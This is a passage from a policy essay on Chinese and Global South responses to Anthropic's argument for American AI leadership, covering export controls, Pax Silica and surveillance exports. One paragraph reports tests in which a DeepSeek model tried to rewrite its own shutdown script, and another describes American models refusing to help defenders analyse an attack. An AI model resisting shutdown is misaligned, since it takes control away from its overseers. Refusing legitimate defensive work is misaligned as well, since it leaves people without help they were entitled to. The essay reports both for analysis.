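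State media have also accused Anthropic of surveillance. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, repeated an industry ministry warning that the company's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic has a reason to collect such information, because it has to enforce its ban on Chinese-owned customers. Its effort to keep its models from an authoritarian state has therefore given Chinese state media a privacy complaint against it.

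In July, Global Times reporters tried to show that Chinese models can make the world safer. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open-weight models, investigated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which Amodei later cited in his call for a slowdown. Leading American models refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

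This is a real drawback of the American precautions, and the rogue agent was also American. But a model that helps without distinguishing attackers from defenders may help the next attacker too. Anthropic sees this danger in Chinese models that comply with malicious requests.

### Academics and industry experts

Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that Chinese open-weight models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and support among developers. She thinks Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's advantage.

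The competition she describes is real. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. These developers probably care more about price than most corporate customers, but larger companies are switching too. Fortune reported that the cryptocurrency platform Coinbase halved its AI spending by pushing more employees to use Chinese models.

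Still, Amodei had proposed denying chips to adversaries in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models a serious commercial threat. Competition may help explain why Anthropic later asked for action against distillation, but it is a poor explanation of why the company wanted chip controls.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, focuses more on investors. He told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security, he argued, they see an AI company as strategic infrastructure, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks of AI seriously.

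Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, which called for a coordinated pause in frontier development, seems to fit his account. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published the report on 4 June, three days after filing confidentially for a share sale and shortly after investors valued the company at $965 billion. To show that AI was close to improving itself, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code recently added to its internal projects. The Fudan paper observes that investors could read the same figure as proof of technical leadership.

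The commentators are right that the figure can be read as both a warning and a sales pitch. But an honest company would have to publish the same kind of figure, because nobody can show that a technology is becoming dangerously capable without showing that it is capable. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure whether the warning is sincere.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, also of Fudan, are more careful about motives. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they grant that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. They share David Sacks's worry that mandatory testing would favour Anthropic over smaller developers, and worry that it would put universities at a disadvantage too, though most universities would never train a model large enough for Amodei's proposal to cover.

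Yao and Guo's best point is that a policy aimed at the long-term safety of humanity would ban fully autonomous weapons everywhere, whereas Amodei asked for a ban only on their *domestic* use. Amodei might say that foreign armies would ignore a wider ban, but a Chinese reader can still see that his proposal protects only Americans from the US government's drones.

Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecommunications commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing AI worldwide requires cooperation with China while trying to widen the American lead over it. The two aims are logically compatible, since a country can seek a stronger position first and then negotiate, as Anthropic recommends.

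Xiang's objection is stronger as a prediction of how Beijing will behave. A government that is behind has a reason to catch up before accepting any agreement that would freeze its position. China has long declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If it treats AI the same way, a wider American lead would make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown.

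Much of this commentary repeats American critics. The Global Times report quotes doubts about Amodei from the BBC, The Atlantic and an American investor, while the Fudan analysis of the pause relies on David Sacks, Sam Altman and several American analysts. Accusations of self-interest against Anthropic from a Chinese academic and from David Sacks therefore don't count as two independent findings.

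### Liu Shengyu and the engineers

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post in mid-September 2026, just after his company released a new model. Zhang translated much of it. Liu writes kernels, the code that makes a model's calculations run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. He predicts that society will move towards either communism, with abundance for everyone, or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control the best technology and most people get weak versions.

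He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. In a comparison he admitted was dramatic, he wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said this was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed there.

The comparison is grotesque, as Zhang says, but the reasoning behind it closely resembles the safer-hands argument. Liu believes other companies would develop powerful AI even if he stopped, so he joins what he calls a cruel arms race in order to keep the technology from the wrong people. Amodei and Aschenbrenner reason in much the same way about China.

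Liu disagrees with them about the remedy. He wants to spread the technology so widely that nobody has a decisive lead. This would address his fear of monopoly but not the danger that some users will build weapons. Following the safer-hands argument would keep powerful models away from some dangerous users but leave a few companies and governments with a great deal of power.

Liu's post had more than 100,000 views in two days, according to Park (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*. Zhang found overwhelming support for it on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms popular with Chinese technologists. Commenters praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Liu wrote the next day that Anthropic had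 not been his main subject and that the views were his own.

Chinese engineers seem to have been less hostile earlier. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports that when Amodei first commented on DeepSeek, many engineers and investors in private chat groups thought he was not entirely wrong, though they felt he left out important facts and was a bit small-minded. Private groups and public comment threads attract different people, so the contrast is only weak evidence that opinion has hardened. Zhang, who knows these circles well, also believes it has.

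### Profit or conviction

Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs and papers as their American counterparts, but study company accounts and opinion polls to work out why Americans act as they do. Zhang thinks so many Chinese analysts look for a financial motive partly because of a conspiratorial habit of mind that dates from the Maoist period. It leads them to look for a coordinated plot against China and to miss both the sincerity of American beliefs and the quarrels among Americans.

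Zhang traces sincere belief in the argument to two sources. Many people at Anthropic come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good, and some people in Washington see AI as a way to secure America's place in the world. Chinese technologists had assumed that Americans in their field shared their mix of utopian hopes and business sense. They are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

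Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good test of the financial explanation. In February 2026, the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic said in its lawsuit that the government's restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Fudan analysis of the pause presents the refusal as part of Anthropic's brand.

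That reading could be right, because a reputation for principle can attract customers. But the same analysts also treat Anthropic's earlier work for the military as a commercial strategy. If they explain both winning and losing a military contract by commercial interest, they should say what action by the company would count against their theory.

Some Chinese writers think Amodei is sincere. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist website Guancha, argued that he fears powerful AI no matter who controls it, and that this explains both his accusations against Chinese laboratories and his refusal to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI without restrictions. The column, which ChinaTalk translated, still says that Anthropic has contributed to America's narrative of technological competition with China. Even Yuyuan Tantian described Anthropic as convinced that it was saving humanity.

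Other commentators cited the Pentagon dispute to challenge the premise that democracies are safer. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) reports that they applied Washington's warning about legal compulsion in China to American AI.

This answer is stronger than any about Anthropic's prices, because it concerns how a democratic government behaved. But Anthropic refused publicly and went to court, and more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting it. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled years ago that companies can't set limits on military use. A user on a Taiwanese forum asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army what it could not do with his models. The episode is a reason to trust the American government less, but it also shows that an American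 company can openly resist it.

### The critics' own interests

Chinese critics who question Anthropic's motives have interests of their own. China's Ministry of Commerce exists partly to defend Chinese companies. State media benefit when American AI policy looks chaotic or hypocritical, and the Atlantic Council sees that motive in their coverage of the Pentagon dispute.

Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China champions open AI to the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model it can't use. If that is right, some Chinese officials accept a premise of the safer-hands argument, that it matters who has the most capable model first.

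DeepSeek has a commercial interest in Liu Shengyu's ideals. A company behind the leaders can win developers by giving its models away, and it gains if customers distrust closed ones. ETO's digest includes a report that DeepSeek was also seeking to raise 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), with the Chinese government among the investors, while its founder kept full voting control. Liu Shengyu warns about a few companies controlling AI, but the passages Zhang translates don't mention what the Chinese government might do with it. By Liu Shaoshan's reasoning about Anthropic, an investor should be as wary of DeepSeek's talk of universal access as of Amodei's talk of danger.

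Censorship distorts what Chinese commentators publish in a way that commercial interest does not. On WeChat, a Chinese engineer can compare Anthropic's power to Hitler's but could not safely write anything similar about the Communist Party. Liu Shengyu cut short his description of communism, a future he favours, because he worried that the censors would block it. The overwhelming support for his post is therefore a poor guide to whether Chinese engineers would trust their own government with AI.

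*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, documents this filtering in a sample of 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western works on advanced AI, including *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four works. Among those about Amodei's essay, 18% did. One financial news provider translated the essay almost completely but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities".

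The original essays remained freely available in China and some writers discussed the sensitive passages, so the author thinks individual editors and contributors probably made these cuts on their own initiative. As a result, many Chinese readers read Amodei's warnings about AI but not his warnings about their government. This may be one reason his September essay, which openly demanded slowing China down, shocked them so much.

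### Chinese support for the safety case

The same study found that 85% of the sources described the Western works neutrally. The study calls this sympathetic engagement, which slightly overstates the result, since a neutral summary need not express agreement. But some readers were clearly alarmed. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat as the front of their car goes over a cliff.

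Chinese institutions have published warnings of their own. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* describes safety tests by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, in which AI agents often behaved harmfully but produced fairly little prohibited or unsafe content. In April 2026, two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders.

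In late November, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The higher figure is more relevant to downloaded copies, which may run without those safeguards.

About a week later, DeepSeek published a risk policy that reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approval to release them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model cleared for the company's own online service will no longer automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. The policy implies that some future model might be too dangerous to give to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with Liu Shengyu's wish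 to supply the most advanced AI to all.

Anthropic and some of its Chinese critics therefore agree about more of the risks than their exchanges in September suggested. This agreement does not amount to accepting American leadership, since a Chinese researcher can believe that AI might escape human control and still think that export controls make the danger worse.

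## How the argument looks from the Global South

Almost no country in the Global South, the usual name for Africa, Latin America, the Arab world and the poorer parts of Asia, has a company near the front of AI development. India, Brazil and South Africa have none. People in these countries have a different complaint from China's. For them, accepting the safer-hands argument means accepting that AI is safest in somebody else's hands, and American export controls affect them even though they had no vote on them.

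The argument's premise about democracy is also less reassuring outside the United States. A US president answers to American voters. People in Lagos or Lima could suffer from an American decision about AI and have no way to punish whoever made it. The premise may give Americans a good reason to prefer American leadership, but foreigners need another reason, such as evidence that Washington would treat them better than Beijing would. *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution, it must shape it* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's Daily Maverick, complains that Africa has little part even in the conversation about AI because it does not lead in producing it.

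Scholars of digital colonialism, the control of poorer countries through technology instead of territory, made a related complaint before ChatGPT was released. In a 2019 article that drew mainly on South Africa, Michael Kwet argued that American companies control software, hardware and networks much as colonial powers controlled ports and railways. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born scientist who also co-wrote the 2026 study of regulatory capture, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that African countries import, with little scrutiny, systems built around Western interests.

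The comparison to colonialism fits the mineral trade best. openDemocracy reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo holds roughly 70% of the world's cobalt reserves, yet most African producers export raw ore while the refining, manufacturing and profits go elsewhere. The comparison fits software less well, because governments can choose not to buy American models, whereas colonies had no choice about their rulers. These scholars are mostly concerned with who profits and who decides, and someone could agree with them about both and still think the world is safer with three frontier developers than with thirty.

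### How the diffusion rule ranked countries

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on where advanced AI chips could go. This "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three tiers, as Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*. The first contained 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import chips almost freely. The third contained China and other adversaries, which could import almost none. Nearly every other country was in the second tier and could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if it reached an agreement with Washington.

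The first tier included no country in Africa, Latin America, South or Southeast Asia or the Arab world. India and Brazil are democracies, so the tiers did not follow the safer-hands argument's distinction between democracies and autocracies. They also did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described the cap as applying to every second-tier country "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", and these countries included almost two dozen NATO members. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from a defence research institute in New Delhi, noted that Singapore, a trusted American partner, was in the same tier as Yemen.

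The rule expressed the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's H100 that is 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the cap allowed about 49,900 H100s. MP-IDSA thought the figure might be only 25,000, because Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 for calculations in which the chip skips unnecessary data. It was probably wrong, since the US regulations require the speed without that shortcut.

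Few countries would have reached the cap soon. MP-IDSA acknowledged that most second-tier countries needed fewer chips than their allowance, and India was then aiming for a supercomputer with 10,000 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer each year did not count towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could also apply for a separate allowance. By the end of 2027, this would have reached the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in each country where the company got approval.

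The limits on cloud companies might have mattered more in the long run. An American company with blanket permission to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and could have put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. India could not have become a main base for Amazon or Microsoft, however friendly it was with the United States.

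The rule's best defence is that containment would fail without something like it. If Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia or buy them through a shell company in Dubai, a ban on sales to China achieves little. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official, praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. The risk of such workarounds is a good reason for security checks on buyers, but a weaker reason for a national ceiling, because the ceiling also applied to countries with no record of passing chips to China.

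The Trump administration withdrew the rule, and with it the ceiling on American chips, on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". In the same announcement, the bureau warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, the main alternative to American ones.

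The withdrawal left second-tier countries better off, but they had no more say in it than in the rule itself. Two months later, AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argued that even fairly rich countries without frontier laboratories depend on the great powers' trade and foreign policies for chips and models. It advised these countries not to be too sure of their place in the next ranking.

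### Pax Silica

The next ranking divided countries by membership of Pax Silica, an American-led programme to build AI supply chains, from minerals to models, that do not depend on China. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. Signatories of that statement commit to favouring growth over strict AI regulation at home, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported.

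India joined Pax Silica after the first seven signatories. It signed the declaration in February 2026, on the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, rejected "weaponised dependency" at the event, according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

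Access to American AI technology attracted India. A year after the diffusion rule had put India in the second tier, Washington was offering trusted partners the full range of that technology, so far without licences. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) welcomed the declaration but expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. Bhandari also advised Washington to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology that its partners had adopted.

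Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have gone further in choosing a side, becoming the eighth and ninth countries to sign Pax Silica. The Emirati company G42 had already sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Neither country elects its government, so Pax Silica, like the diffusion rule, selects for alignment with Washington more than for democracy. A defender could answer, correctly, that Western alliances have always included some autocracies. But then the argument for American leadership in these countries rests mainly on security and trade, not on accountable government.

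Most of Southeast Asia has avoided choosing between the United States and China. Only Singapore and the Philippines have signed Pax Silica, while Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia made separate trade deals with the United States that cover minerals (Simanjuntak, *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*, 2026). The two signatories have different reasons. In a 2026 survey by the Singaporean institute ISEAS, 76.8% of respondents in the Philippines said they would side with the United States over China if they had to choose, while 66.3% in Singapore chose China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. ISEAS mostly surveys officials, researchers and business people, so these figures reflect the views of people who influence policy rather than general public opinion.

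The Philippines also gets a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon, but protesters in Manila opposed it on Independence Day in June. The group behind the protest feared that the country's minerals would supply an industry controlled by "foreign corporations and imperialist powers". It objected to the Philippine government's choice as much as to Washington's.

No African country has signed. The South African news site TechCentral asked the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, whether the United States had invited South Africa to join, and he indicated that it had not. South Africa mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum and 38% of its manganese, which gives it something to bargain with. It is also a founding member of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. About 10 of that organisation's 29 founders are African.

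Malatsi says South Africa is not choosing sides. When TechCentral asked how neutrality would protect the country's access to advanced chips, he replied that it kept decisions free of "geopolitical barriers" and that the government would try to preserve access to the best technology. That doesn't explain where the chips would come from if Washington reserved them for its partners. Washington also seems less and less willing to accept neutrality. A leaked draft State Department letter warned the 35 signatories of the AI statement against joining China's organisation as well.

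### The loss of access in June 2026

India's membership in Pax Silica made no difference when the June order led Anthropic to shut down its two best models, less than four months after India joined. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, points out that India is Anthropic's second-largest market.

Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, said the next day that there was "simply no alternative" to sovereign AI, meaning AI under India's control. He added that the cut-off made this clearer than any policy argument could, according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Others proposed an annual fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion), or urged Indian companies to adopt open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous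 AI Infra Development* reported that the government had begun planning AI infrastructure under domestic control.

Indian officials raised the matter with their American counterparts at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington later that month. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, came away believing that Washington would not take back technology it had already let India use. "I think that was an assurance," he told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. His wording was tentative, and a spoken promise would not bind a later administration and might not bind this one in an emergency.

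Helberg defended the order in July, saying that the United States had wanted to prevent cyberattacks on its own critical infrastructure and that of its allies (interview with Seth, 2026, in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead*). If the danger was real, this is a serious defence. A government that worries about AI has to be able to withdraw a model quickly, so it can't guarantee foreign customers that it never will. But allies could reasonably ask for a warning, a way to appeal, or continued access for their hospitals and banks, none of which they had in June.

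Helberg has since called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and recommended strong partnerships with the United States instead. Simanjuntak thinks the June order cast doubt on whether such partnerships can be trusted, and that most of Southeast Asia considers separate deals with Washington safer. Those deals would not have protected anyone from the order either, though they commit a country to less.

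### Domestic capacity, open models and a seat in rule-making

Surya and many other Indian politicians want India to build its own AI. The proposed fund is probably too small to produce a frontier model, since its annual budget is only about a thirteenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue. But a much weaker model is enough for a court to translate documents or a clinic to summarise records.

Chips are the harder problem. As Bhandari notes, India's computing power comes from Nvidia and Google processors, so a "sovereign" Indian model would still run on American hardware. This dependence is milder than renting Claude, because the United States can refuse to sell India more chips, but the ones already in Indian data centres would keep working.

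Open-weight models are the cheaper option, and many of the best are Chinese. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, had started from Meta's and Google's models before releasing a version built on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the following month, so its government evidently sees no contradiction between joining an American-led group and using a Chinese model.

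After June, these models have an obvious appeal because nobody can take back a model that a user has already downloaded. But some critics see a second dependency. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the idea of "data colonialism", argued in 2019 that this new colonialism had at least two centres of power, the United States and China. Users abroad have no influence over whether a Chinese company releases its next model, and they can't count on DeepSeek to release one under its new policy of approving each release separately. A country that built its public services on DeepSeek could keep its existing version but might fall steadily further behind.

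The third demand is for a say in making the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body on AI, examined seven international governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. The group's leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

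Beijing has encouraged this demand. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which passed without a vote and had more than 140 co-sponsors. Washington has been hostile to the demand. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

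As defenders of American leadership might argue, a body of 193 governments would probably be too slow to deal with a dangerous model, and some of its members would probably weaken any rule on surveillance. Still, a UN forum could give countries a hearing without giving each a veto. The Cairo Review adds that as American laboratories grow more secretive, even allied governments will find it harder to tell how close the laboratories are to dangerous capabilities. Those governments would need information before a vote could be much use to them.

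Countries might get more by bargaining together. Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian governments could jointly ask for technology transfer, local processing of minerals, or advance notice before Washington restricts a model. She doubts that they will, because the countries with the most minerals, Indonesia and the Philippines, have the most to gain from separate deals.

### Chinese surveillance exports

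Defenders of the safer-hands argument reply that a larger Chinese role would also harm people in these countries. Anthropic's May paper lists China's sale of surveillance tools to other autocracies as one reason to fear a Chinese lead.

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries, and American companies 32. Feldstein did not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones, so these numbers measure how far the technology has spread but are weak evidence of abuse.

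In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such bias. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This is the best evidence for the defenders' reply, but it doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline. A government that has already decided to crush protests has a reason to buy surveillance technology.

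Two cases show how the harm can happen. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees in Uganda had helped security officials break into the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, and that police then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper found no evidence that executives in China knew. The New York Times reported that a Chinese-built network of 4,300 crime-fighting cameras in Ecuador also sent its footage to a domestic intelligence agency with a history of harassing opponents.

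These cases are also a problem for advocates of sovereign AI. In both countries the customer was the victims' own government, so more national control over technology would not have helped Bobi Wine.

But Western countries and their allies sell surveillance technology too. A 2023 study by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain estimated that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent more than $1 billion a year on it, buying from suppliers in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China. In Mexico, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that journalists, lawyers and activists had been targeted with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Israel was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica. The United States has sometimes acted against an ally's company, as when it put NSO on its trade blacklist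 in 2021.

The larger problem for the defenders is that an American lead in frontier models would not stop this trade. Chinese companies built it up while American laboratories were ahead, and cameras with facial recognition need far less computing power than a frontier model. Conditions on what buyers do with the technology would address the harm more directly. The diffusion rule included such a condition, requiring second-tier companies that wanted the larger chip allowance to give assurances that they would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. That requirement ended when the Trump administration withdrew the rule.

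## What a company's self-interest proves, and how defenders answer the charge

Critics as different as David Sacks and Global Times have pointed out that Anthropic profits when people believe the safer-hands argument. Defenders reply that a claim isn't false just because the speaker gains from it. Rejecting a claim because of its source, without looking at the evidence, is the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who warns a customer about a weak lock may hope to sell a new one, but the lock may still be weak. Likewise, the number of chips Huawei can make doesn't depend on who benefits from the estimate.

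This reply works well for the parts of the argument that outsiders can check, but less well for what Anthropic reports about its own models and customers. Critics can accept that the company's self-interest doesn't refute these reports and still say that it makes them weaker evidence. Discounting the reports for that reason is reasonable, as long as critics don't conclude that the reports are false.

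### How large the discount should be

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then a company makes the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the listener's new belief. It needs two more numbers, which are the chance that the company would make the claim if it were true and the chance that it would make it if it were false:

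new belief = (0.5 × chance if true) ÷ (0.5 × chance if true + 0.5 × chance if false)

In an illustrative case, a company that profits from a claim might make it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Hearing the claim would then raise a listener's belief in it from 50% to 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If the claim would cost the company money, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, and the listener's belief would rise from 50% to 86% (0.30 ÷ 0.35).

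Even the self-serving claim raises belief slightly, so a critic is mistaken to treat Anthropic's profits as evidence that China is harmless. Silence can be more informative than the claim. With the first pair of numbers, a company that could profit from the claim stays silent with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so its silence lowers belief to 33%.

The company's claim is discounted mostly because of the chance that the company would make it even if it were false. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and courts can all reduce that chance. For instance, since Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, investors have been able to sue it over misleading statements. If such pressures cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.3, the same self-serving claim would raise belief to 75%. But they reduce it much more for statements about revenue than for forecasts of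 what the Chinese government would do with AI.

The 0.8 doesn't require anyone to be lying. People who think building frontier AI is reckless rarely start companies to build it, so the founders of these companies probably sincerely believe that someone responsible has to build it first.

Nvidia's argument that selling fewer chips in China only creates customers for Huawei deserves similar skepticism. In early 2025 a ChinaTalk interviewer put this argument to Amodei, who conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He thought this would be too late to matter, because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. His concession is better evidence than the rest of his answer because it supports the other side.

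Amazon provides another example of evidence against interest. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, writes that Amazon told the US government about the jailbreak that prompted the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and stood to lose from the shutdown, so its warning is better evidence of a real problem than the same warning from OpenAI would have been. But Amazon also develops its own models, and it may not have expected the government to react so strongly.

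### What five firms gain and what they ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both stand to gain from chip controls. But the industry blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI also joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in urging Washington not to restrict open models. Amodei did not want a ban either, but he asked for mandatory safety tests of all models, open and closed, before release.

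| Firm | Effect of chip controls | Effect of safety rules | What it has advocated | Where it has acted against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gains, because Chinese rivals have less compute | Pays for tests and delays, but may gain if rivals find them harder | Tighter chip controls and mandatory testing | Turned away Chinese-owned customers; refused the Pentagon's terms |
| OpenAI | Gains in the same way | Pays for tests and delays | Relief from state rules in 2025; a coordinated slowdown in 2026 | Stopped supporting chip controls, according to Mowshowitz; opposed curbs on open models |
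| Meta | Gains as a model developer | Pays for tests and delays; could lose freedom to release open-weight models | Lighter regulation; its trade association resisted stronger chip controls | No clear case |
| Nvidia | Loses sales in China | Little direct cost, but loses if rules reduce demand for chips | Chip sales to China; no curbs on open models | Stopped licensed shipments to China in November 2026, without giving a reason |
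| Andreessen Horowitz | Depends on which companies it has invested in | Its start-ups could face costs and delays | Defeat of SB 1047; candidates who favour light regulation | No clear case |

Nvidia's support for chip sales to China and Anthropic's opposition both fit the companies' financial interests, so neither is strong evidence about whether the sales should be allowed. A position that goes against a company's interests is better evidence. If OpenAI really has stopped supporting controls it would profit from, that is a little evidence that the case for them is weaker than Anthropic believes. But OpenAI also depends on Nvidia for chips and on the goodwill of a White House that has allowed sales to China, and either could explain the change.

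A firm's consistency can also be evidence of its motives. Masnick points out that some venture capitalists who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful AI models cheered when Trump shut down Anthropic's. Someone who opposed this power on principle would have objected both times. Loyalty to Trump and dislike of Anthropic are simpler explanations for the investors' reaction, though they may have decided that this shutdown was justified.

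### The sacrifices Anthropic claims

Anthropic's defenders rely mainly on costly signals, which are actions requiring a sacrifice that an insincere company would be unlikely to make. By Bayes' rule, such an action is evidence that the company means what it says.

In October 2026 the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the leaked draft bill. Amodei answered with a list of things the company had done in the past year that were good for safety but bad for business. These included supporting SB 53, filtering biology questions strictly, delaying Mythos, resisting the Pentagon, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and recently contributing 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes but said his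 own list far outweighed Calvin's.

Neither list proves much, because each man chose his own examples from the many decisions a large company makes in a year. Amodei also counted Anthropic's support for export controls as a sacrifice. That is a poor example because Anthropic benefits from the controls, even though supporting them probably annoyed the White House.

Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list came at substantial cost. He also thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, left Anthropic no real choice. If so, those decisions reveal little about the company's motives.

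### Revenue from Chinese-owned customers

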